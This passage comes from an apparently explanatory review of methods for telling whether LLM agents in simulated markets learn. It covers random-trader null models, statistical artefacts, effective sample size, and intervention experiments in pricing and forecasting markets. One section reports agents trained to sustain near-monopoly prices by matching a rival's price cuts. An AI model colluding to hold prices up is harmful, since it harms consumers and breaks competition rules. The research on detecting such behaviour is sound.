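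Duffy describes two more comparisons of people with random traders. In Van Boening and Wilcox's experiment, sellers incurred large costs only if they chose to enter the market. People were less efficient there than in ordinary double auctions, but random traders were significantly less efficient than people. Sadrieh measured how often traders made offers that earned them less than the equilibrium price would have, with the difference going to whoever accepted. Inexperienced people made this mistake about as often as random traders did, but they learned to avoid it with experience. Unlike α, Sadrieh's measure is based on the behavior of individual traders.

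A price change that follows a change in market rules can also be mistaken for learning. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, but in experiments with people it pushed prices down, and researchers had suggested that traders changed their strategies. Gode and Sunder imposed a ceiling of 47 on random traders in a market with an equilibrium price of 46.5. The average price fell from 46.5 to 45.01 because the exchange rejected every offer above 47. Their simulations reproduced five of the seven effects seen with people. One of the other two was a brief overshoot in prices after the ceiling was lifted, which random traders can't produce because it depends on remembering the ceiling.

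An agent's profit is also an unreliable sign of learning. In a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s, more than 30 trading programs competed for $10,000 in prizes. The best performer was Todd Kaplan's "sniper", which mostly waits until the gap between bid and ask is small or time is short, then takes the deal if it is profitable enough. Cliff notes that the sniper does not adapt to market activity, yet it beat programs with sophisticated learning algorithms.

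These results suggest which statistics could reveal learning:

| Observation | Do constrained random traders produce it? | Where it is more informative |
|---|---|---|
| High efficiency | Yes, if they can make repeated offers | Markets with large entry costs |
| Average price at equilibrium | Yes, if supply and demand are symmetric | Asymmetric markets |
| Prices narrowing within a round | Yes | Markets with constantly renewed supply and demand |
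| α falling from round to round | Only by chance | Any market that repeats identical rounds |
| Each trader's profit moving closer to its equilibrium profit over rounds | Only by chance | Any market that repeats identical rounds |

The last measure, profit dispersion, is the square root of the average squared gap between each trader's actual profit and its profit at equilibrium. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that in Gode and Sunder's experiments profit dispersion tended to fall over time among people, though only weakly, but not among random traders. Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, note that random traders' prices don't improve over time either. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, is more measured than the 1993 conclusion, writing that some important market outcomes are robust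 to differences in trader intelligence and others are sensitive to them.

Changes between rounds are easy to test because random traders begin each round in the same state. If their five rounds produce five different values of α, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, so the chance that α falls every time is 1 in 120. In Smith's first test, α is higher in the later round for only one pair of rounds, the third and fourth. Only 5 of the 120 orders have at most one such pair, so random traders would do this well about 4% of the time.

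The same calculation works for the language models' average α values. GPT-5.4 mini also has one pair out of order, which again gives 4%. GPT-5.4 has two, which gives 12%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has seven out of ten, which gives 88%. But with three populations, the chance that at least one would do as well as mini by luck is about 12%. This test ignores the size of the changes, and mini's α more than halved, so a test on the separate runs could give a clearer answer. Even if that test ruled out random traders, the change could still come from some effect of a longer prompt or a later round number other than learning.

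### When the economy's rules produce the pattern

In simulations of asset markets and whole economies, researchers often look for patterns known from real data, such as price bubbles. Duffy and Ünver (2006) produced bubbles and crashes with traders only slightly more sophisticated than Gode and Sunder's. Each trader's asking price is a weighted average of a random number and the previous period's average trade price, and traders become less likely to buy as the end of the market approaches. They chose the weights to match human data, so the close fit to that data is partly by design. But because the traders never change their method, a bubble followed by a crash doesn't show that anyone learned from the bubble.

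Whole-economy simulations also contain formulas for wages, prices and interest rates. EconAgent, which Nian Li, Chen Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example with LLM agents. The agents act as households and decide how willing they are to work and how much to spend. When demand for goods exceeds the stock, the code raises both prices and wages by random amounts that tend to be larger when the gap is larger. When the stock exceeds demand, the code lowers them. Another formula, called a Taylor rule, raises the interest rate when inflation is above target and lowers it when unemployment is above its normal level.

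Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, is almost entirely built into this environment. The code calculates output by multiplying the number of people working by fixed hours and productivity. If 94 people in 100 work instead of 95, output falls by about 1.05%, whatever the households' reasons. Similarly, a link between inflation and interest rates reflects the Taylor rule and isn't evidence that households have adapted.

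The Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher, depends more on the agents. If many households stop working, output falls, goods run short, and the code raises prices. That gives high inflation with high unemployment, the opposite of a Phillips curve. The usual pattern appears only if households also cut spending enough to leave goods unsold. Li and colleagues compared the LLM agents with rule-based and trained agents and reported more realistic results from the LLMs, which suggests that the households' decisions mattered. But a household could make those decisions by responding the same way every month to current wages and prices, so a realistic Phillips curve doesn't require learning.

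The market's code can also make a price recover after a shock. For example, households might together spend the same amount of money every month on a fixed supply of goods, while the code changes the price each month by 10% of the proportional gap between demand and supply. If a shock doubles the price, households can afford only half the goods. That 50% gap lowers the price by 5% in the first month, and the price keeps falling until demand equals supply again. A chart of the price would look like an economy learning to recover, even though the households spent the same amount every month.

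### How to build a null model

A null model is a simulation with the same rules but with agents that can't learn. It helps separate the effects of the market's rules from those of the traders' strategies, as Ladley explains for random traders. Any pattern that the null model doesn't produce must have some cause beyond the rules.

Building a null model starts with the original code. The reservation prices, order of turns, stopping rule and any formulas for wages or prices should stay the same, since changing whether an exchange clears old offers was enough to halve efficiency. If the simulation removes bankrupt firms, the null model must remove them too. Evolution experiments use a similar control, called a neutral condition, in which success does not affect which agents get copied.

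Choosing the null agents that replace the originals is harder. Agents that choose at random among all legal actions are the weakest baseline, because an LLM population could beat them just by understanding its instructions. Agents that choose at random but avoid losses provide a stronger test. A still stricter test would reuse the LLM agents' own behaviour from the first round. The researcher records each action and the conditions in which it was taken, and in later rounds the null agents draw from the actions recorded under similar conditions. They would keep the LLMs' habits, such as improving offers by one cent, but would not adapt to the results of earlier rounds. If the agents have an explicit learning rule, it is simpler to turn it off. In ZIP, for example, setting β to zero fixes every trader's margin for the whole run.

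The researcher should choose the statistic before looking at the results, then run the null model many times. Suppose the statistic is the fall in α from the first round to the last, and 19 of 999 null runs show a fall at least as large as the one in a single LLM run. Counting the LLM run itself gives a p-value of (19 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 2%. If the LLM result is an average of ten runs, the researcher should compare it with averages of ten null runs, because averages vary less than single runs.

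It also helps to run a population that certainly learns, such as ZIP traders, through the same market. If the chosen statistic doesn't differ between them and the null model, it won't detect learning in LLM agents either. Efficiency can fail this check badly. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* compared learning traders with random ones and found that learning raised efficiency sharply when old offers stayed in place, but slightly lowered it when the exchange cleared them after each trade, as Gode and Sunder's did.

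## Can correlations between outcomes and later behaviour show learning?

The log of a simulation records what each agent earned in every round and what it did next, so a researcher can check whether one predicts the other. This comes closer to the definition of learning from experience than any market-wide statistic. Researchers use five kinds of measure:

- the correlation between an agent's profit in one round and the next change in its price or strategy
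- the trend in prices, errors or profits over rounds
- a regression, or fitted formula, that predicts an agent's next action from past prices and payoffs
- rank persistence, the correlation between the agents' ranking at one time and their ranking later
- agreement, the extent to which agents make the same choices

All five can come out high when no agent has learned anything.

### Why a random seller seems to respond to its profits

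Suppose a seller draws a new price at random each round and ignores everything that happened before. Call its price p_t and the variance of its prices σ². The next change is p_(t+1) − p_t, and because the two draws are independent,

covariance of p_t with the next change = −σ²

variance of the change = 2σ²

correlation = −σ² / (σ × √2 σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

Suppose a seller draws its price each round independently at random from the same distribution. An unusually high price is likely to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low price by a higher one. If profit falls linearly as the price rises, because expensive goods don't sell, the correlation between profit and the next price change is +0.71. The seller therefore appears to raise its price after good rounds and cut it after bad ones, as a sensible learner might.

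The artefact appears because p_t affects both sides of the comparison. One way to avoid it is to compare how often the seller changes its price after bad and good outcomes:

D = P(change after a bad outcome) − P(change after a good outcome)

A seller who draws from ten equally likely prices changes price 90% of the time after either kind of outcome, so D is zero.

That works only if the prices are equally likely. For example, a seller might charge $2 in a random 90% of rounds and $3 in the rest, in a market where $2 always sells and $3 never does. It changes price after 10% of its good rounds and 90% of its bad ones, so D is 80 percentage points even though the seller has learned nothing. Comparing good and bad outcomes that followed the same price fixes this. If $2 sells in some rounds and is undercut by a rival in others, a random seller's next price has the same probabilities after both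 outcomes, so D is zero again, however often the seller charges each price.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports similar rates for pairs of LLM agents in repeated negotiations. The agents repeated their allocation after 51.5% of rounds in which they had not overdrawn, so they changed it after 48.5% of these "wins". They changed it after 84.3% of rounds that were not optimal, the "losses". Some rounds count as both, because a round can be neither overdrawn nor optimal, so the 36-point gap is not quite D. This overlap can't have created the gap, because agents who changed equally often after every kind of round would have had the same rate in both groups. But a habit of repeating some allocations more than others, whatever the outcome, could have created it, since the rates don't hold the allocation constant.

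In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 32 agents trade five American stocks using price data from 2024. Each agent used either technical trading, which relies on price patterns, or fundamental trading, which relies on company accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent saw its own profit and the average profit of the other style, then decided whether to switch.

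Half the agents had a prompt telling them to respond when the other style had earned better returns. Li and colleagues scored how closely each agent's switching followed those returns, then compared every agent in this half with every agent in the other half. With GPT-4o mini, the agent with this prompt scored higher in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half (p = 0.04). With the other three models, all now dated, the figures were 59%, 51% and 51%, none distinguishable from chance, so even this instruction had little detectable effect in most of the models.

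Their clearest result is that agents prompted to dislike losses scored higher on loss aversion with all four models (p between 0.0003 and 0.004). The score adds up the drops in returns over the periods when returns fell and the agent kept its style, so an agent that never switched for any reason would get the highest possible score. Showing that losses mattered would also require counting how often agents kept their style after gains.

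### Trends over rounds

A trend is the simplest evidence of learning to collect. In the repeated auctions of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, the prompt included every earlier bid and an instruction to learn from previous rounds, but agents' average bidding error was no smaller in the last five rounds than in the first five. A modest improvement can go undetected in a short run. Over 15 rounds, for example, a correlation between round number and error has to exceed about 0.5 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

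Agents can also respond strongly to experience while their performance stays flat. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) gave models repeated individual choices over 100 rounds. In most tasks, the rate at which they chose the better option did not change significantly. Yet on average, their choices matched a simple rule that follows recent outcomes in 78% to 91% of decisions. An agent that always picks the option that did best in the previous round uses its experience every time but may never improve.

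Rising or converging trends are harder to interpret. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) paired an LLM agent with a rival that always played the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could gain by changing only its own decisions. Over 100 periods, the LLM agent tried various strategies, then settled at the equilibrium values of 150 for production, 20% for investment and 60 for profit. The paper attributes this to learning through market feedback.

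The agent that converged to equilibrium against a fixed rival may have learned. A fixed rival is a good design because the agent can't be reacting to changes in the rival's behaviour. But the path alone doesn't rule out that the model recognised a textbook game partway through. When two LLM agents played each other, prices rose gradually and levelled off above the equilibrium. A researcher who took convergence to equilibrium as the sign of learning would count the first case and miss the second, although the agents could have learned in both.

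Trends also arise by chance when agents anchor on their last price. If each price is the previous one plus a random step, the series is a random walk and can move far in one direction. Across many long random walks, a fitted straight line accounts for 60% of the squared variation around the average. The usual significance test for a slope assumes that rounds vary independently around the line, so the slope of such a series will often be statistically significant.

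Even a real trend may not come from agents learning. In Pilgrim and colleagues' population, accuracy rose although no agent had a memory. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents bet on 50 questions and kept their winnings, so accurate agents had more to bet on later questions. This could make the market's price more accurate without any agent improving.

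Steadily growing demand can also make high profits correlate with high later prices. Comparing agents within the same round removes this effect, because the growth in demand affects all of them. For example, a researcher can check whether the agents that earned less than others in round 6 changed their behaviour more in round 7.

### Fitting a rule to each agent

Regressions can separate several influences on the next action. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents in a simpler relative of the forecasting market, where six agents forecast only one period ahead. In one version, higher forecasts raised the price, as in a stock market. In the other they lowered it, as when farmers who expect high prices grow too much. The equilibrium price was 60 in both. For each agent, they fitted

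forecast = α₁ × last price + α₂ × own last forecast + (1 − α₁ − α₂) × 60 + β × last price change

A positive β means that the agent follows trends. Among people, the average β was 0.67 in the market where forecasts pushed the price up and zero in the market where they pushed it down. GPT-4 came close to both figures. GPT-3.5 also had a β near zero in the second market but followed trends more strongly than people did in the first.

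The agents may not have learned from each market whether trends were worth following, because their instructions told them which kind of market they were in. A single β for the whole run also describes a fixed method, such as always adding the same fraction of the last price change. To show that the method changed, the researcher would have to fit early and late periods separately. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues instead mostly left out the opening periods, before forecasts had settled near the price, as earlier work with people had done. Including those periods gave broadly similar estimates.

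The first market has a further problem. Its price equation implies that

last price − 60 = (20/21) × (average last forecast − 60) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the agents agree with each other, an agent's last forecast and the last price are almost the same number. The regression then can't tell whether the agent is following the market or repeating itself.

Fitting each agent separately, as they did, avoids an error that comes from pooling unlike agents. Suppose seller A has good outcomes in 90% of rounds and changes its price in 10% of rounds, regardless of the outcome. Seller B has good outcomes in 10% of rounds and changes its price in 60%, also regardless of the outcome. Over 100 rounds each:

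| | After good outcomes | After bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 9 changes in 90 rounds (10%) | 1 change in 10 rounds (10%) |
| Seller B | 6 changes in 10 rounds (60%) | 54 changes in 90 rounds (60%) |
| Both together | 15 in 100 (15%) | 55 in 100 (55%) |

The pooled figures show a 40-point response to bad outcomes, but neither seller responds this way. Researchers often correct for differences between agents by subtracting each agent's average, but this creates a new artefact in short runs. If an agent's T prices are independent random draws, any two of them have a correlation of −1/(T − 1) after the subtraction. With five rounds, as in the double auction of Struski and colleagues, the correlation is −0.25, so agents seem to correct high prices in the next round.

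A formula that includes a learning rate can fit agents that don't learn in that way. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fitted several models of learning to choices in a repeated game. For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 under ordinary prompting, the best fit was a reinforcement-learning model, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The researchers then simulated choices from the best-fitting models and compared them with the real ones on how often players switched, what they earned and how often they chose one of the options. Although the reinforcement-learning models had fitted better than the other candidates, they generally failed to reproduce the agents' behaviour.

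*How language model agents reshape price competition* proposes a rule for price-setting agents, called downward-biased belief search. Every 25 periods, the model read a summary of its market history and its own earlier plans, then produced a set of probabilities over possible prices instead of setting each price directly. The rule keeps much of the previous set, gives more weight to recently profitable prices, and mostly avoids prices above the range it currently favours, trying only a few of them. According to the paper, this explains why prices fall when such agents compete with each other and why they profitably undercut slower algorithms.

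A single rule that fits behaviour against two kinds of opponent is better evidence of learning than one correlation, and this rule explicitly uses past profits. But it only approximates the model, and a different rule might fit equally well, such as one that depends mostly on the model's old plans and little on profits. An experimenter could distinguish the two rules by changing the reported profits while leaving the plans alone.

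### When forecasts set the price they are judged against

Economists usually test forecasts with the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which Saxena and colleagues applied to every agent in their forecasting market:

actual price = α₀ + α₁ × forecast + error

Forecasts are unbiased if α₀ = 0 and α₁ = 1, and Saxena and colleagues call an agent biased when the data reject these values. In single-model markets, they found bias in 75% of Qwen3-14B agents, 22% of OpenAI o3 agents, and no Gemini-3-Flash agents. In the original experiment, 69% of the human participants were biased.

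An agent can make unbiased forecasts without learning. Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 throughout, and the price was also constant at 60, so its forecasts couldn't improve. The regression can't be estimated in this case, because every pair of α₀ and α₁ values for which α₀ + 60α₁ = 60 fits perfectly.

Unbiased forecasts also do not imply that agents have found the fundamental price. Most o3 agents passed the test, but all of their markets produced bubbles, with prices peaking at about 810 on average. In GPT-4.1's markets, the average peak was only about 66, even though 81% of the agents failed the test.

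The test is difficult to interpret here because the forecasts help to set the price. Suppose all six agents share one forecast, F_t, that drifts at random from one period to the next. The price depends on the forecast for the following period, which is F_t plus a random step, so

p_t = (F_t + random step + 3) / 1.05 = 2.86 + 0.95 × F_t + noise

The intercept and slope are close to 0 and 1, the values expected of unbiased forecasts. These agents forecast fairly well because the price moves toward whatever they predict.

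Saxena and colleagues also split the forecast errors into two parts, using a method from the human experiment:

average of (forecast − price)² = average of (forecast − mean forecast)² + average of (mean forecast − price)²

The first part on the right is the dispersion error, which measures how far the agents differ from each other. The second is the common error, which all the agents share. In the market with six different models, the common error made up 41% of the total. Saxena and colleagues infer that the agents coordinated to some extent, which they take to suggest that the agents were adapting to signals from within the market.

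Some common error is unavoidable. If six agents make independent errors of equal size, the squared error of their average forecast is one-sixth of a single agent's, so the common share is 17%. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the common share is (1 + 5ρ)/6, so a common share of 41% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.29.

That correlation could come from the price history that all six agents read. For example, one agent might always forecast the last price, while another always adds the last change to it. After prices rise from 80 to 100, they forecast 100 and 120. If the price then falls back to 80, their errors are 20 and 40. The average squared error is 1,000, and 900 of that (90%) is common to both agents, because their average error is 30. The common share is this high even though neither agent has adapted its method or responded to the other.

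Saxena and colleagues have a better argument for adaptation in the same market than the 41% figure, which fixed rules can explain. Two of the six models forecast 60, or very close to it, when they traded only with copies of themselves. The price rose above about 655, which could not have happened if both had kept forecasting 60.

### Agreement among agents

Identical programs make the same choices from the start, so agents that agree have not necessarily learned from each other. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), four copies of a small Qwen model set prices in two markets of two sellers each. When the model always gave its most likely reply, all four copies made identical choices, so the researchers had to add randomness to the copies' replies before running the study.

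Different models can also agree without influencing each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave models various trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that depended on the gap between price and fundamental value. The rest of the responses were still correlated between models, more strongly among capable ones. A capability score based on the MMLU-Pro test predicted the correlation with an R² of 0.58, in a regression that also controlled for whether two models had the same provider. The 21 pairs analysed come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations.

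*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this background agreement directly in live trading. The study gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money to trade at real market prices for seven days. The agents came from four model families, with five groups of ten in each family. In each family, one group's agents were isolated, while agents in the other four groups had some way to read messages or notes from other members.

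In two model families, agents that could communicate held more of the same stocks than isolated agents did. Average overlap between pairs of Grok agents was 8% in the isolated group and 20% to 44% on the three message boards. For DeepSeek, it was 14% in isolation and 30% to 40% with communication. But all 50 agents running Anthropic's Opus bought the chipmaker TSM, whether or not they could communicate, and 46 of them did so on the first day. Five isolated agents bought it at the same price in the same second. Without the isolated group for comparison, these matching purchases could have been mistaken for imitation.

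The researchers could detect influence better by comparing pairs of agents in which one could see the other's new post with pairs in which neither could. Each morning a queue started the agents in an order unrelated to their returns or activity. Some pairs started less than a minute apart, too close for either agent to see the other's new post. In other pairs, the later agent almost always saw the earlier one's post. Both kinds of pair had the same model, instructions and news. The researchers made the same comparison in isolated groups to allow for the effect of timing. Any remaining difference should come from seeing the post.

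Seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it (95% interval 1.7 to 11.8). Pairs of agents that couldn't see each other's posts still shared a new phrase 14% of the time. Seeing a post had no detectable effect on that morning's trades (2.4 points, interval −4.1 to 9.3). Communicating pairs placed a matching order on 21% of mornings and isolated pairs on 11%, but fresh posts don't account for much of that difference.

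Influence may have worked more slowly, since Fayaz and colleagues traced several trading rules that took one to four days to spread through a group. But they had only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so a group's own history could explain many of the differences between groups. Agreement did not bring good results either. The accounts gained 0.6% overall, while a fund tracking the American stock market gained 1.9%, and shared positions in chipmakers caused most of the losses.

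### How many observations is one run?

When agents behave alike, having more of them adds little evidence. Suppose n agents have outcomes with the same variance σ², and each pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent agents would give σ²/n, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 agents with ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent agents, n_eff, is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding agents hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The six forecasters with a 41% common error count as about 2.4 independent forecasters.

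A researcher who treats the 20 agents as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time will then give one about 55% of the time. In a test of whether agents raised their prices on average, one shock that reached all the agents in a single run could easily produce a "significant" result.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* uses the effective number of forecasters to describe its ten agents. Their errors were correlated partly because some questions were hard for all of them, so a low effective number doesn't mean they copied each other.

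Comparisons between agents in the same run are less affected, because a shock that hits every agent equally cancels out. The 16 agents in each half of Li and colleagues' comparison therefore provide more information than the formula implies. But they all traded the same five stocks in the same year, and a different year might have given a different result.

The safest approach is to resample or compare whole units that don't interact with each other. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) studied pairs of agents in repeated games and resampled whole pairs 10,000 times to calculate its intervals. Communication made agents switch actions less often, but this stability could have left them stuck with a bad choice, so the researchers checked separately whether payoffs improved. Payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round, depending on the game.

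### Wealth ranks depend on how long the run lasts

In the 100-agent town, Regmi and colleagues ranked agents by wealth at the start and end of each run and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means no agent changed rank. They also measured the share of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution, which would be 80% if the final ranking were unrelated to the initial one.

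| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation | Agents that changed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

The agents' relative positions look almost fixed after two weeks but not after twelve. Every 12-week run had a lower correlation than every 2-week run, which would have a 1 in 715 chance of happening if length made no difference and the runs were independent. The 26-week figure comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 12 to 26 weeks is due to chance. The share of agents that moved to a different fifth was almost the same at 12 and 26 weeks.

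The falling correlation might suggest that some agents learned to earn more and overtook others, but luck could produce it too. Suppose agents keep their starting wealth and add a random income each week, unrelated to anything they have done. If the variance of weekly income is k times the variance of starting wealth, the correlation between starting wealth and wealth after T weeks is

1 / √(1 + kT)

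With k set to 0.038, the formula matches the observed correlation of 0.964 at two weeks. It then gives 0.83 at 12 weeks and 0.71 at 26, not far from the measured 0.832 and 0.752. The comparison is rough because the formula describes wealth itself rather than ranks. Random incomes would also tend to spread wealth out, whereas inequality in the town fell slightly. Still, a decline of this size can occur without learning.

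A high correlation between early and later wealth also doesn't show whether agents learned, because wealth accumulates. An agent that starts rich will probably still be rich two weeks later, whatever it learns. Ranking agents by weekly earnings instead would remove this head start, but a well-paid job or a busy shop could still keep the same agents at the top of the ranking.

The length of a run also limits what other tests can detect. When Regmi and colleagues deleted the agents' memories, the rank correlation changed by only 0.1%. But they made this comparison over two weeks, when ranks had barely started to change, so memory had little time to affect them.

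## Do agents change their behaviour when the market changes?

When a seller cuts its price after a bad week, researchers can't tell from the log whether the bad week caused the cut. They can test this by causing a bad week themselves. In this kind of experiment, called an intervention, they change one part of the simulation, such as demand, payoffs or opponents, keep the rest fixed, and compare the results with runs without the change.

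The comparison is sharpest when the runs are matched, meaning that they share starting conditions and random seeds. If an outcome has variance σ² across runs, and matched runs with and without the change have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2σ² × (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, this is a tenth of the variance for unmatched runs, so ten matched pairs are as informative as 100 unmatched pairs.

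### Copying a market to change one thing

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) matches its runs more closely than most studies do. In its pricing game, two firms set prices every period. The program copies a running market, including each agent's history, notes and future random seeds, and forces one firm in the copy to change its price for a single period. For example, both firms might be charging 1.81 when the program makes one charge 1.63. If the other firm then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1 per unit.

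They also made copies without forcing any change. Models on a local server gave the same answer in both copies in 94% to 98% of calls, but models reached through OpenAI's online service did so in only 23% to 45%. The mismatch adds noise without favouring either copy. As a second check, they looked at the size of the response. A firm that cares only about its current profit would still cut by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts, so a response in that range isn't a sign that the firm is punishing its rival.

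The test can separate agents that look the same from their profits. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied its last price, and trained another copy against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each trained agent then played against itself, both pairs earned almost monopoly profits. After a forced 10% cut, the agent trained against the copier didn't react at all, while the agent trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full. (Only four of nine training runs against the undercutter produced an agent that made cheating unprofitable.)

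The agent that matched the price cut learned nothing during the test. Its weights were fixed, and it had already learned in training to copy the other firm's last price. An intervention can show that a change in the market caused a change in behaviour, but this doesn't show that the agent learned, because an agent following a fixed rule can also respond to the market.

### Giving an agent different opponents

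Saxena and colleagues changed the opponents in their forecasting market. They first ran each of 15 models for 50 periods in markets made up of six copies of the same model. Five models produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Seven produced no bubbles, but their prices moved away from 60 or kept fluctuating, and most of their agents made biased forecasts. The other three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, stayed at or very close to 60.

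Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in all 20 of its runs, with an average peak of about 919. When Saxena and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and changed nothing else, none of 40 runs produced a speculative bubble. When they kept reasoning off but told the agents to look for curved trends, such as exponential growth, bubbles returned in 52% of 40 runs. These experiments changed the agents rather than the market, but they show that bubbles can depend on how a model extrapolates, even when agents have the same prior experience.

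Next, they put a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. GPT-5 Mini made the same switch as Gemini-3-Flash, from forecasting 60 to following the trend. The prompt doesn't reveal who else is in the market, so the new opponents could affect the sixth agent only through prices and its own results. These are the averages, with an all-Qwen market for comparison:

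| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Earnings of each Qwen agent beside it | Periods for a bubble to form | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Both models adapted, but Gemini-3-Flash earned 38% more than its neighbours, while GPT-5 Mini earned 21% less. According to Saxena and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini moved gradually from the fundamental price to a blend of methods and then to pure extrapolation, while Gemini-3-Flash soon began to reason about what the other participants would forecast. Even Gemini-3-Flash earned only 41% of the 1,300 points available for a perfect forecast.

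An agent can improve its forecasts without earning more, because an error of 7 or more earns nothing. Reducing an error from 100 to 50, for example, gains no points. To judge whether adapting increased an agent's earnings, it would be better to compare them with those of a program that forecasts 60 in every period, in the same seat beside the same five models, rather than with the neighbours' earnings. That program would earn nothing whenever the price was 67 or higher, so GPT-5 Mini may have gained a good deal by switching and still finished behind the Qwen agents.

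High earnings don't show that agents are learning either. *How language model agents reshape price competition* describes LLM sellers that undercut standard learning algorithms, and attributes their profits to faster adaptation. But a seller with a fixed rule of charging slightly less than the last price it saw could also profit if its rivals kept their prices high.

The Qwen agents' behaviour also changed after the swap, because they react to a price that the sixth agent helps set. Each forecast has a weight of one-sixth in the average, so raising the sixth agent's forecast by 100 raises the price by about 16. The table shows that bubbles formed and burst faster with Gemini-3-Flash in the market, and formed more slowly with GPT-5 Mini. A researcher could study the sixth agent alone by replaying a recorded series of prices to it, but its forecasts would then have no effect on the market.

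### Did the agents switch methods?

Saxena and colleagues compare this behaviour to a heuristic switching model, a kind of model that William Brock and Cars Hommes introduced to economics in the late 1990s. Each agent has several simple forecasting rules and tends to use the ones that have worked well recently. In a common version, the probability of using rule k is

exp(s × U_k) / Σ exp(s × U_j)

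where U_k is the rule's recent score, the sum covers all the rules, and s sets how strongly scores affect the choice. When s is zero, the agent picks among the rules at random.

Suppose an agent has two rules, "forecast 60" and "continue the trend". The price has been rising by 4 each period and is now 76. The first rule missed by 16 and would have earned nothing, while the second was exactly right and would have earned 1,300 points. If scores are in thousands of points and s is 2, the agent now uses the trend rule with probability 93%. The agent is learning from experience in the richer sense, because past results change its method.

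When the price stays at 60, both rules forecast 60 and earn the same score. Gemini-3-Flash's constant forecasts when all the agents were Gemini-3-Flash therefore don't show which rule it was using after the first few periods. An agent that starts at 60 and then always continues the trend would keep forecasting 60 in that market. In a market with five Qwen agents, the same agent would follow the bubble up and seem to have switched rules, although it had used one rule throughout.

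Some evidence counts against this simpler explanation. The agents described a change of method in their written justifications, and GPT-5 Mini went through a mixed stage as it changed. Saxena and colleagues also read the justifications as showing that the agents recognised that forecasting 60 was earning them too little. In an earlier experiment, one human participant similarly forecast the fundamental price for four periods before starting to follow the trend.

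An agent's written justification does not always match its forecast. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined a bubble among agents running GPT-3.5, a much older model. Prices stopped rising when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the price to rise further. They attributed the lower forecast to randomness in the model's replies.

A researcher could test the switching explanation by holding prices fixed and changing the agent's results. Two copies of the agent would see the same price history, but one would see accurate past forecasts with high earnings and the other would see past forecasts of 60 with no earnings. Both copies would make the same forecast if the agent only continues the price trend, but the second would be more likely to abandon 60 if the agent switches according to recent performance.

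### The highest price two stubborn agents would allow

The market with six different models provides a mathematical check on whether agents changed their forecasts. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had both kept forecasting 60 here, the other four could at most have forecast 1,000 each. The highest possible average forecast would be

(4 × 1,000 + 2 × 60) / 6 = 686.7

and the price equation turns this into

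(686.7 + 3) / 1.05 = 656.8

Saxena and colleagues give the limit as 654.5 in a footnote, about 2.3 lower. They may have divided the dividend of 3 by six along with the forecasts, which would give about 654.4. The difference doesn't affect their argument, because the prices they report are well above both figures. Those prices mean that at least one of the two models must have forecast more than 60.

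This doesn't prove that both agents moved away from 60. If one had stayed at 60 and the other five had forecast 1,000, the price could have reached 806, so only a higher price would show that both had moved. Breaking the limit also doesn't show why a forecast changed, because a fixed trend-following rule can break it as easily as a learned one.

### Reversing the effect of forecasts

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues changed the market's rules instead of the opponents. Their study is a test of older models, since they ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024. It compares two markets with an equilibrium price of 60. In the positive-feedback market, higher forecasts raise the price:

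price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise

In the negative-feedback market, higher forecasts lower it:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

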